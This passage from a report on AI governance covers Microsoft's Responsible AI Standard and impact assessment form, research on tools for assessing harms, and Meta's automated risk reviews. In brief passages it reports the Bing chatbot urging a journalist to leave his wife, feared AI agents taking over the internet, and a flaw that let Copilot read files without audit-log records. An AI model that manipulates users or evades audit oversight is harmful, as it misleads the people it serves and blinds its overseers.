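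The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This may be stricter than the rule Amodei wants, which would require a company like Hugging Face to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care before it could recover its losses. Under the draft, the company might only have to show that OpenAI's agents had broken in.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in February 2027, they would begin in August 2028. That is almost a year after the end of the 6-to-12-month period in which Amodei feared AI agents could become able to take over the internet.

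## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and its impact assessment

While Congress debates what to require of developers, companies build AI products under their own rules. Microsoft has published its rules in unusual detail, along with the form that its product teams fill in before they start building. The second half of its 2023 blueprint, which also proposed licences for powerful models, describes this internal system under the title "Responsible by Design". The system is meant to help teams find, measure and reduce potential harms ahead of time, using steps they can repeat for each product.

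### From six principles to seventeen goals

In 2018 Microsoft adopted six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Engineers may not know from these what to build differently, so the company wrote the Responsible AI Standard to turn the principles into instructions. The first version dates from 2019. Microsoft credits the second to a core group of more than 30 people, including researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers.

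In that second version, Microsoft (2022) divides the principles into 17 goals and the goals into requirements, many of which come with recommended tools. One of the three fairness goals covers systems that affect who gets jobs, loans, housing, education, healthcare, insurance or welfare:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle | Fairness |
| Goal | Minimise differences in how the system allocates opportunities between demographic groups |
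| Requirements | Identify the groups at risk; set a maximum acceptable difference; test the system; rework the design to reduce the differences |
| Tool | Fairlearn, a software toolkit for measuring and reducing such differences |

Nine of the 17 goals apply to every AI system. Five apply only to certain kinds, such as systems that inform decisions about people, and the other three refer teams to Microsoft's separate policies on privacy, security and accessibility.

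The Standard lets teams set many of the targets their systems must meet. A team that misses its target for human oversight must agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the gap until it can close it, but the Standard does not require the team to delay the release. On fairness, a team must try to reduce the differences between groups, but it can release a product with some differences remaining if it tells customers about them and documents any factors that justify them. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a change that helps one group can make the system less accurate for another, but it also means that how strict the Standard is depends on the people who review the work.

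Each part of the company has its own reviewers, who must approve an impact assessment before development starts. Product groups have Responsible AI Champions, employees who advise their colleagues on the Standard and watch for problems. The Office of Responsible AI coordinates the system and handles the riskiest cases. The Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, holds quarterly oversight meetings, and a committee of the board oversees the whole programme. All these people work for Microsoft or sit on its board.

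Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says the company substantially restructured the Standard over the past year. The new version has separate chapters for AI that Microsoft develops and for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Some requirements always apply to a given type of product, and others apply only in particular scenarios, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft can therefore add rules for a new danger without rewriting the rest. The form described below dates from 2022, but the criteria for sending a project to special review have barely changed since.

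### The impact assessment form

Microsoft (2022) released the impact assessment template for use with the second version of the Standard. Teams first complete the template while defining the product. They must update it at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage.

The first part covers basic information, including what the system does, what need it meets, which countries and languages it will serve, and who will review the assessment. The team also lists the intended uses, stating who will use the system, for what purpose and where. The same feature can have different uses, each with different possible harms. For example, a company could use face recognition to unlock an office door or to greet guests in a hotel lobby.

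In the second part, the team assesses each intended use separately. It starts with fitness for purpose, explaining how the system will solve the problem and what evidence would prove that it does. Microsoft's (2022) guide to the template gives the example of software that treats a smile as a sign of emotion. Such software may detect smiles very accurately and still be unfit for its purpose, because the emotion itself is not visible.

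The team then lists everyone the system could affect, with the potential benefits and harms for each. The list should include customers, the people the system evaluates, bystanders, communities and possible attackers. The guide's example is an imaginary system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. Patients could benefit by using the predictions to plan childcare around their recovery. But patients with low incomes may have left hospital early because they could not afford to stay. A system trained on their records might predict short stays for low-income patients even when they are seriously ill, and so reduce their access to beds. This harm is easy to miss later because the predictions could match the historical data very well.

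The second part ends with multiple-choice questions on how mature the technology is, how complex the task and setting are, and how much control people have. The options for human control range from only responding to system alerts to having to approve every result.

The third part covers what could go wrong. The team checks for restricted uses, which the law or company policy limits, and lists unsupported uses, for which it has not designed or tested the system. It also describes known limitations, predictable failures and possible misuse. The guide suggests imagining a very negative news story about the system. In the fourth part, which is much shorter, the team defines what data it needs and judges whether any existing data sets are suitable.

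In the last part, the team collects all the harms in one table, matches each to a goal in the Standard where possible, and proposes a way to reduce it. The team talks to potential reviewers about any harm it has not yet addressed. At a minimum, the product manager must then confirm that the form is complete. The sign-off table has columns for the reviewer's name, the date, comments, and confirmation that people with different expertise contributed, but none for whether the product should go ahead. Later readers may therefore find it hard to tell how strongly a reviewer supported the project.

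### What triggers a Sensitive Uses review

A team must report a project to the Office of Responsible AI if its use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict someone's human rights.

Staff from the office's Sensitive Uses team then examine the project with the product team, its Responsible AI Champion and other specialists. They start from the impact assessment and also question the product team directly. The most novel or consequential cases go to a panel of Microsoft experts from fields such as engineering, human rights and law. The review ends with project-specific requirements in addition to those in the Standard, or with a decision not to build the project.

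The triggers are broad, which is sensible at this stage because a mistaken referral does far less harm than a missed one. Their weakness is that the product team decides whether its own project meets them, and a team that fails to imagine a misuse has no reason to report it. For generative AI products, Microsoft now asks employees a few factual questions and uses the answers to route each project automatically to the relevant requirements, with quality checks. A factual question, such as whether the product can send emails by itself, leaves less room for optimism than a question about its effect on human rights.

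### A worked example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a team plans a tool called Shortlist that scores applications for warehouse jobs. Employers in Britain and Germany would upload CVs, and the tool would invite the highest-scoring applicants to interviews and reject the rest. The team intends to train it on ten years of British hiring decisions.

| Part of the form | The team's first answer | Change to the design |
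|---|---|---|
| Countries and languages | Britain and Germany | Launch only in Britain until the team has German data and test results |
| Fitness for purpose | The scores agree with past hiring decisions | Train the tool on how well recruits did the job |
| Potential harms | Parents and carers may score low because of career gaps | Remove career gaps from the score; compare results by sex, age and disability |
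| Role of humans | The tool proceeds unless a recruiter intervenes | Reject nobody until a recruiter approves it |
| Unsupported uses | Choosing which current staff to dismiss | Prohibit this use in the contract and in the instructions |
| Misuse | Applicants hide keywords in white text | Delete invisible text before scoring |
| Sensitive Use | Yes, because it affects access to employment | Report the project before development and follow the office's requirements |

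The answer on fitness for purpose should change the design most. A tool that agrees with past recruiters has learned to copy them, including their mistakes and prejudices. Data on job performance is better, but it exists only for people who were hired, so the tool would never learn that a rejected applicant could have done well. The team could reduce this problem by asking employers to interview a small random sample of low-scoring applicants.

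Adding a recruiter's approval is a limited safeguard, because a recruiter with 900 rejections to approve may click through them without reading the applications. The Standard addresses this risk by requiring the team to evaluate human oversight in realistic conditions where possible. The team could place 20 strong applications near the bottom of the ranking and count how many the recruiters find. If they find only three, the team needs a different screen or a shorter list, or should stop ranking applications automatically.

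The fairness goal requires a numerical target. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply in a test, and Shortlist selects 25 women and 75 men for interviews. It has selected 6.25 percent of the women and 12.5 percent of the men, a difference of 6.25 percentage points. If the team has set a maximum difference of 2 points, it must rework the tool. After the team removes career gaps from the score, Shortlist selects 36 women and 64 men, or 9 percent and 10.7 percent. The difference is now 1.7 points, so the tool passes.

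The team could still choose a bad measure, because the Standard allows either an absolute or a relative limit on the difference. If an employer wants only 20 interviews and the tool selects 4 women and 16 men, the selection rates are 1 percent and 2.7 percent. The gap of 1.7 points is within the limit, even though a man's chance of an interview is more than two and a half times a woman's. A limit on the ratio of the two rates would catch this, so a good reviewer would question the choice of measure before looking at the result.

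Applicants also need a way to understand the decision, because another goal covers people subject to decisions that a system informs. The team could show them the main factors that lowered their score. This would help applicants correct a misread CV, but it would also help others manipulate the ranking.

### What the process has changed

When Microsoft released the second version of the Standard in June 2022, it announced that its facial analysis service would stop inferring people's emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access to these features immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for people who are blind or have low vision. It also began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition and explain how they would use it.

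This was a real loss for a product already on sale, and the reasoning on emotions matches the guide's example about smiles. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett had already found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to emotion, so the Standard probably did not reveal the problem. It more likely gave Microsoft a procedure for acting on criticism it already knew about.

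Sensitive Uses reviews also led Microsoft to turn down a deal with a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. The company concluded that it was too early to use the technology in such uncontrolled settings and that society needed laws for it first. For Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic copy of someone's voice, reviews led Microsoft to limit who could buy the service and to require the speaker's consent and active participation. People who may lose their voice to illness can still use it to preserve a copy.

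More recent reviews have changed how products behave. The team behind Copilot Health, which answers health questions, realised that users often leave out important details, so it designed the product to ask follow-up questions. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a more serious cause. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, needs a user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. According to Microsoft, its developers also made it refuse to evaluate individual employees' performance.

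All these examples come from Microsoft, which naturally chooses cases that reflect well on it. A less flattering one is the AI version of its Bing search engine, which it released as a preview in February 2023. Microsoft had tested the underlying model for months and used its full responsible AI system to prepare. Within days, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* published a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations after learning that very long ones could lead the chatbot to respond in the wrong tone. Limited previews are part of Microsoft's method, and this one led to a quick correction. But the case also shows that a thorough review before release can miss a fault that ordinary users find almost immediately.

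### How many reviews Microsoft carries out

The only figures on the scale of the process are Microsoft's own. From July 2025 to June 2026, it counted more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. More than 30 percent of the Sensitive Use cases involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30 percent involved products built for particular customers. About a fifth of those products were for healthcare and life sciences.

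Microsoft processed almost 150 Sensitive Use cases in the 11 months to May 2023, or about 14 a month. In the latest year it processed about 38 a month, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900.

Microsoft reported in 2023 that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time. That is more than 115 full-time staff, plus many others who contributed part of their time, for a company that puts AI into most of its products. For 2026 it reports that 99 percent of employees completed conduct training that includes responsible AI. This training spreads awareness, but it is a poor substitute for reviewers with enough time to challenge a product team.

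These numbers count every review, whether or not it changed anything. Microsoft describes the 2,500 generative AI cases both as reviews it conducted and as cases employees submitted for guidance, so some may have received much less scrutiny than others. The share of projects that reviewers refused, delayed or substantially changed would be a better measure of the system's strength.

### How it compares with ISO/IEC 42005 and EU law

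Two newer assessments cover many of the same topics. ISO/IEC 42005, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in May 2025, is a guide for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Like Microsoft's template, it covers intended uses, foreseeable misuse, affected people, benefits and harms. It also includes an example form. It is voluntary, so organisations can adapt it freely.

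The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use AI, which it calls deployers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, how often and for how long, whom it could affect, and what harm it could do. They must also describe who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

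| | Microsoft's template | ISO/IEC 42005 | EU fundamental rights assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The product team at Microsoft | Any organisation that chooses to | Public bodies and certain private deployers |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, under company policy | No | Yes, by law |
| When | Before development, then at least yearly and before each release stage | At times the organisation sets, ideally throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
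| Who sees the result | Internal reviewers | Whoever the organisation decides | The national market surveillance authority; for most public authorities, a summary also goes into a public database |

The EU assessment is required by law and its results go to an outside body, but it takes place after the developer has chosen the training data and the design. A deployer that finds a serious problem at that stage can do little except demand changes or refuse to use the product. Microsoft's teams start early enough to change those choices themselves, but they know less than a deployer about the people the system will affect.

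The EU duty also has a gap. A German city council that used Shortlist to hire staff would have to assess the effect on applicants' rights and notify the authority. A private warehouse company using the same tool usually would not, although hiring counts as a high-risk use in both cases. Shortlist's developer would have to manage risks and keep technical documentation, but for this type of product it could check its own compliance before selling. So even under EU law, the company that makes a hiring tool does much of the assessment itself. These duties are due to take effect with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

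### Can a company review itself?

An obvious objection to Microsoft's system is that the company writes, reviews and keeps the assessment. A product manager who wants to launch has a reason to describe a harm as unlikely, and a reviewer may not want to antagonize colleagues. The 2022 Standard requires documentation for customers, including a system's limitations and remaining differences between groups. It does not require Microsoft to publish the assessment, so an applicant rejected by Shortlist would probably never learn that the team had foreseen the problem.

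A good argument for doing at least the first review internally is that employees know the product and may be more candid about possible harms in a private document than in one a future plaintiff could quote. This justifies some confidentiality during design, but it is a weaker reason to keep the whole assessment private after the product goes on sale.

In 2023 Microsoft wrote that guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone", and it has since added outside checks to its own review. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) highlights certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Microsoft has also used ten outside firms for general risk testing, and another eight firms and government institutes to test for severe dangers such as biological weapons.

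These checks address only part of the objection. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing impacts, so a certifier can find out whether the process exists and whether staff follow it, but this does not establish whether the team behind a particular product judged its harms correctly. Outside testers can find faults the team missed by examining how a product behaves, but they may not see what the team predicted or why it accepted the remaining risk.

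Microsoft's experience supports giving outsiders more access. External researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to read files without leaving the usual record in customers' audit logs. Microsoft fixed the fault and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft researchers have also found serious weaknesses in common methods of testing AI safety, including the use of one AI system to grade another. A reviewer who relies on such a test may approve an unsafe product in good faith.

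For Sensitive Uses, Microsoft could publish a summary of the harms it identified, the changes it made and the risks it accepted, leaving out security details and trade secrets. Customers may soon ask for this information, because the AI Act lets a deployer rely on an assessment that the developer has already done. A European city council that buys a high-risk product from Microsoft, for example, will have a reason to request the completed impact assessment form.

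## What studies of practitioners show about impact assessments

Microsoft's examples suggest that an impact assessment can change a product, but the company chose them itself. Researchers have studied the practice at many other companies, mostly by interviewing the people who do the work. The review of 161 such studies by Deng and colleagues shows how responsible AI work has spread through the industry but contains little evidence on whether that work has improved products.

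### The review of 161 studies

The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew. They searched computer science databases and journals in other fields, then followed the citations in each paper until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 that collected evidence from people working in industry. The field grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

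Interviews are the most common research method, with an average of 27 people interviewed per study. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, but only three studies involved observing and questioning people while they worked, and even fewer used controlled experiments. All nine reviewers, including the five from Microsoft Research, had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They could therefore have been tempted to overstate progress, but they give the obstacles at least as much space.

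Deng and colleagues pair each kind of progress with an obstacle:

- Practitioners are more aware of responsible AI than they were in 2019, but more than 120 studies found that even people assigned to the work often lack expertise or training.
- Companies have created specialist jobs and regular procedures, but more than 120 studies reported that building products takes priority.
- Toolkits and checklists are in wider use, but over 100 studies found many of them too abstract for engineers' daily decisions.
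- Teams consult users and outside experts more often, but they usually involve users only after settling the main features.

In early studies of fairness testing, developers discovered bias by chance or raised it in casual conversation. Since 2023, researchers have described companies with their own testing procedures, some of which begin while the team is still defining the problem. But a tool does not help much if its users misunderstand it. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting people's sex from the data. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a career gap.

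Most of the evidence for progress comes from comparing different people at different companies, so some of the apparent change may reflect who took part. One study instead interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is better evidence that attitudes changed, but it does not show that they built anything differently.

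### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An impact assessment can have four outcomes: a team fills in the form, it lists harms it would otherwise have missed, it changes the design, and the product harms fewer people.

For Shortlist, the imaginary hiring tool, the team might complete the form, notice that parents could score low because of career gaps, and remove those gaps from the score. More parents might then get the interviews they deserve. But any of these steps can fail. The team might record the problem and launch anyway. Or it might remove the career gaps and find that the tool still gives parents low scores, because it has learned to penalise part-time work instead.

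Most experiments on impact assessments measure only the quality of the form or the number of harms people list. Both are much easier to study than a product's effect on its users.

### Making the form easier to use

In the earlier study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), researchers asked teams of students to complete one of three well-known impact assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot. Some teams assessed a general-purpose chatbot, and others one that interviewed job applicants. The form's design influenced how students perceived the risks and who they thought was responsible for them. Changing the form may therefore change what a company's employees worry about, even if the product stays the same.

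Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, developed a new report format at Nokia Bell Labs. They first interviewed two compliance experts, then revised the template over several rounds with 14 AI practitioners and six more compliance experts. The final version covers the system's intended use, its risks and ways to reduce them, its benefits, and who is responsible for it. It groups risks by whether they come from the technology, from people's interaction with it, or from its wider effects on society. Practitioners found this grouping easier than the lists of affected groups in laws and standards.

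The researchers tested the template by producing a report on a real app for improving meetings. Eight other practitioners from the company that developed the app and five other compliance experts compared this report with one in a more conventional format. They rated the new report more complete and broader in scope, though they gave it lower marks for meeting the EU AI Act than for meeting two voluntary standards.

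This is modest evidence that the format is useful. The raters read a report that the researchers had assembled from answers supplied by two of the app's developers. They did not complete the template for a product of their own, so the test could not show whether doing so would help them discover a harm.

A long report can also put off the people who need to read it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed the main information into a short card with simple language and tables. They tested it on 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant read a card about one imaginary supermarket system and a full report about another. One system recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout, and the other read licence plates in the car park. After reading each one, they wrote an email supporting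 or opposing the system.

Emails based on the card scored 3.33 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for those based on the report. Participants also finished faster with the card. Compliance experts, for example, took about seven and a half minutes instead of ten. The public benefited too, but their emails based on the card still scored lower than those of the two professional groups.

Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used, which made the comparison fairer. But their marking scheme gave credit for covering risks, data, benefits and safeguards, and the card has a labelled section for each, so some of the gain may come from writers following its layout. The experiment also measured how well people argued for a decision, not whether they made a better one. Several participants thought the card left out details they needed, so a review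 board would probably want the full report as well.

### Software that suggests possible harms

Other researchers have tried to help teams find harms they would not have thought of. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) designed an early tool, AHA!, to generate examples of how an AI system might harm different groups of people. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several similar tools, including ExploreGen, which suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the EU's risk categories.

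Among the earlier tools, *Farsight* (2024) had the best controlled test. It works alongside the software a developer uses to write instructions for a language model. It displays news reports about related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, the people each use might affect, and how it might harm them. The developer can edit or delete any suggestion.

The researchers recruited 42 Google employees and assigned 14 to each of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version of it, and a written guide based partly on Microsoft's advice. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then used their assigned aid to examine software that detects abusive language. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

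On average, the Farsight group listed 2.4 more harms in the final task than in the first, and the group with the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The group with the written guide showed almost no change. Before using the tools, most participants started with technical failures, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more of them thought about who would use the product and for what, including people who might misuse it. Farsight users therefore seem to have learned to think this way without the software, at least for a few minutes afterwards.

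Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the extra harms as no more likely or severe on average. But the raters disagreed so much that their scores are weak evidence of quality. For example, when a participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood of that harm at 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. The experiment therefore can't show whether a longer list contains valuable warnings or mostly distractions.

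Participants also complained that *Farsight* did not help them fix the problems it identified. One felt anxious after learning about misuses they could do little to prevent. Others thought of remedies themselves, such as human review before a website removes a post. The only person in the paper who abandons a product is a fictional teacher, who decides that an essay-marking app would do more harm than good.

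Product teams usually complete assessments together, so Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia tested AI help in groups (*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, 2026). They ran ten workshops with 54 participants, who considered either a companion chatbot or software for allocating donated kidneys. Some teams could ask an AI tool to suggest ideas, sort their notes or find related incidents.

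For the chatbot, teams with AI help produced 48 percent more ideas, and raters scored them higher on six of eight measures. The ideas included benefits and ways to reduce risks as well as the risks themselves. The number of risks rose by only 20 percent, from 80 for teams without AI to 96 for teams with it. Almost half of the extra ideas were benefits.

For the kidney software, the number of risks was similar with AI (46) and without it (42), and the ratings differed little. The researchers conclude that AI helps less when a subject needs deep expertise. That is plausible, but their raters worked in law or AI engineering and may not have recognised an especially good point about transplants. Each comparison also involved few teams.

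Participants who had AI help with the chatbot became less anxious and more comfortable about using or recommending it. They had thought of more ways to reduce its risks, and their confidence might be justified if those safeguards were built, but nobody had built them. An assessment could therefore make a team feel safer without making the product safer, so reviewers have good reason to check whether the team has kept its promises.

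### Developers who think responsible AI does not concern them

People who volunteer for research on responsible AI (RAI) may already care about it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reach people who do not. Three of the researchers later took part in the review of 161 studies.

The researchers first spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation in 2023 and interviewed some of its staff. Its governance team had prepared templates and training and actively offered help, but many data scientists ignored them. One skipped the fairness section of a template because it did not support her immediate task. Another team completed its forms afterwards, just so it could tell clients that it had done so. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, said the project had none.

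The researchers then used AI to write "sticky stories", short accounts of surprising and serious harm that a developer's own system might cause. In one example, software for scheduling lift repairs delays work on an accessible lift because few people use it, and a disabled employee who depends on the lift is trapped inside for hours. The story shows how a system can discriminate against disabled people even if it collects no information about disability.

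To attract less enthusiastic participants, the researchers advertised their experiment as research on evaluating machine learning. Most of the 29 practitioners they recruited did not already promote responsible AI. Each completed part of Microsoft's impact assessment template for a project of their own without seeing any stories, then completed another part after reading either two sticky stories or two ordinary AI-written stories of similar length.

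The sticky stories greatly increased effort. Participants who read them spent 5.4 minutes on the first part and 16.6 on the second, while the other group spent 7.5 and 8.3. Those who read the stories also identified an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group. One participant first denied that stereotyping was relevant to the system, then recognised a possible problem from the experience of his wife's country.

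Participants spent part of the extra time reading, and some asked for more stories. A researcher was also present, so people may have tried harder than they would at work. The experiment compares the two kinds of story fairly, but everyone did the part without stories first, which makes each group's own improvement harder to interpret. Choosing stories for their shock value is also risky, because a team might prepare for a dramatic accident and neglect a common but less dramatic fault.

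Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants to ask whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described changes, such as collecting data from more diverse people, adding safety filters or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had read ordinary stories reported a concrete change to a product.

These replies are the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that an assessment affects design, but they are weak evidence. People who had acted on the session had more reason to reply, and the researchers did not inspect their products. Even if every reply was accurate, only six of the 25 people contacted reported a change.

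### Why nobody has measured the effect on users

The experiments reach different outcomes:

| Study | Form | Harms listed | Design | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report template, Bogucka and colleagues | Raters found it more complete | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Card, Bogucka and colleagues | Readers wrote better emails | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Farsight* | Not tested | More harms, even without the tool | Not tested | Not tested |
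| AI in workshops, Govers and colleagues | Not tested | More risks, especially for the chatbot | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sticky stories, Nahar and colleagues | Participants completed part of it | More categories of harm | Six people reported changes | Not tested |

The gap exists partly because researchers have little access to company records. To find out whether an assessment changed a product, they would need earlier designs, the completed form and the decisions that followed. Companies rarely share these because they may contain trade secrets or evidence that a customer could use in court. Even the organisation that let Nahar and colleagues watch its meetings did not allow them to record anything.

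Researchers rely heavily on what employees tell them. An employee may describe the official procedure instead of what usually happens, or avoid sounding indifferent to harm. Only two of the 29 participants in the sticky-story experiment openly dismissed responsible AI, and the researchers suspected that others were hiding similar views.

Few studies last long enough to follow a product from first design to public use. A tool that makes people list more harms in one session may have no effect a year later, especially if the company cuts the time available for assessments. Deng and colleagues call for longer studies and for researchers to spend more time inside companies.

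The choice of participants also limits the results. Only nine of the 161 studies included people from Asia, while most participants came from the United States and Europe. The review gives conflicting figures for the American share, 130 of the 161 studies in one passage and about 38 percent in another. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI that classify data or make predictions, so their findings may not apply to a frontier laboratory, where a few teams release a general-purpose model that other companies build into thousands of products.

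Measuring harm to users would also take a large experiment. Suppose 10 percent of new products lead to a serious complaint within a year, and a thorough assessment would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 430 products with the thorough assessment and 430 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A single research group could not arrange this, but Microsoft probably reviews enough generative AI products each year. It could randomly assign some products to its current assessment form and others to a more demanding one, then compare complaints and faults after release.

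### Do assessments build skill or produce paperwork?

Supporters see assessments as training. The *Farsight* results fit this view, since participants found more harms even after they stopped using the tool. Some interview studies also report that testing for fairness has become a habit among developers whose companies encourage it. Govers and colleagues argue that teams learn to understand a product's consequences by working them out together. Many of their participants wanted to think of their own ideas before asking AI for help. If Govers and colleagues are right, a team that lets AI complete the whole form will lose much of the benefit, even if the form looks better.

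Critics see assessments as a way to look responsible. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents but keeps making the same decisions. They cite research on American companies that responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up formal personnel procedures. Courts accepted these as evidence of good conduct, even where the companies' practices had not changed. An AI law that requires only a completed assessment could have the same result.

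Some companies now count good documentation in performance reviews. Supporters can reasonably say this rewards careful work that used to go unnoticed. But it could also reward an employee for describing a risk well when it would have been better to stop the project.

The critics have stronger evidence about what happens under ordinary deadlines. Nahar and colleagues watched people at work, though in only one organisation, and found a lack of time and interest that many of the interview studies also describe. The evidence that assessments build skill comes mainly from short sessions with a researcher present. It shows that many developers can learn to anticipate harm, but not that their employers will give them time to do it or let them act on what they find.

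The authority to make developers change a system may matter more than the design of the assessment form. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) examine how assessments can hold developers responsible for harm. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argue that an assessment must describe impacts that closely match the harms people actually suffer, and that some outside forum must be able to make the developer change the system. Better forms and tools help mainly with describing the harms, and an executive who wants to launch can still overrule a product team that has listed every serious one.

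Deng and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. For Shortlist, a regulator could ask for the interview rates of parents and other applicants before and after the team removed career gaps from the score. A company would find it much harder to meet that request with paperwork alone.

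## Meta's automation of product risk reviews

Many of the practitioners in these studies said they lacked time for assessments. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has the same problem. It carries out tens of thousands of risk reviews a year, and its product teams want to release new features quickly. In 2025 it began automating most of the reviews.

### The privacy settlement behind the reviews

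Meta has a legal duty to review its products for privacy risks. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2019 the government accused it of breaking that settlement, partly by misleading users about their control over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must cover the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice. Meta must then record whether it approved, conditionally approved or rejected the product. The order does not specify that a person must do the review.

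Meta must write a longer report for riskier products, including completely new products, products for minors, and products that use health, financial or biometric information. The report must list any known safeguards the company chose not to use and explain why. Every quarter, the reports go to the chief executive and an independent assessor, and the FTC can ask for them. Microsoft's impact assessments, by comparison, go only to its own reviewers.

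Meta reviewed products for harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content, as well as for the privacy risks in the order. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews and had to approve a new feature before it could reach billions of users.

### The plan to automate up to 90 percent of reviews

On May 31, 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) revealed internal documents describing a new process:

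1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an automated system immediately returns a decision that identifies the risks and sets requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team confirms that it has met the requirements, then launches.
4. People review the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more advice.

Suppose a team builds a feature that shows users which of their friends are nearby. The team reports on the questionnaire that the feature collects location data, and the system requires the team to get users' consent and delete the data after 30 days. But a violent former partner could use the feature to follow someone. If no question covers stalking, the team can meet every requirement and still launch a dangerous product.

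Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch products, among other things. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive warned that launching more products with less scrutiny would create more risk.

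Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", would keep using human expertise for new and complex issues, and was auditing the automated decisions. The documents, however, showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both could be true, because some changes in these areas, such as a small change to a teenager's settings page, may carry little risk. But according to NPR, the team that wants to launch a change now usually judges whether it is small.

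Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work and was necessary for a company that wanted both speed and quality, provided people checked the system. The change may affect European users less, because Meta's Irish headquarters will keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union.

### Who makes the decision

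Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an interview described in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed that teams would use a questionnaire, but said that people would write rules in advance and software would apply them. For example, the software could apply standard data deletion rules to a new product. Any issue that the software flagged or the rules did not cover would go to a person.

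A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it. A language model can process an unusual project but may also produce false information or answer the same question differently on another day. Sherman's account therefore makes the system sound more predictable than NPR's did. It does not answer Krieger's objection, because a rule can only use what the team reports.

By March 2026, Meta was describing a larger role for AI. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product wrote that AI does the first pass in most cases. It fills in forms, compares products with laws and company policies, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Finding problems that early helps because they take much less work to fix then than just before launch.

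Protti also wrote that experts double-check the AI's work, but did not say whether they check every case or only a sample. If Meta does 30,000 reviews a year, checking them all would mean checking about 120 each working day. He reported "dramatically better outcomes" without giving an error rate, an audit result or the number of problems the system had caught.

### Cuts to the review staff

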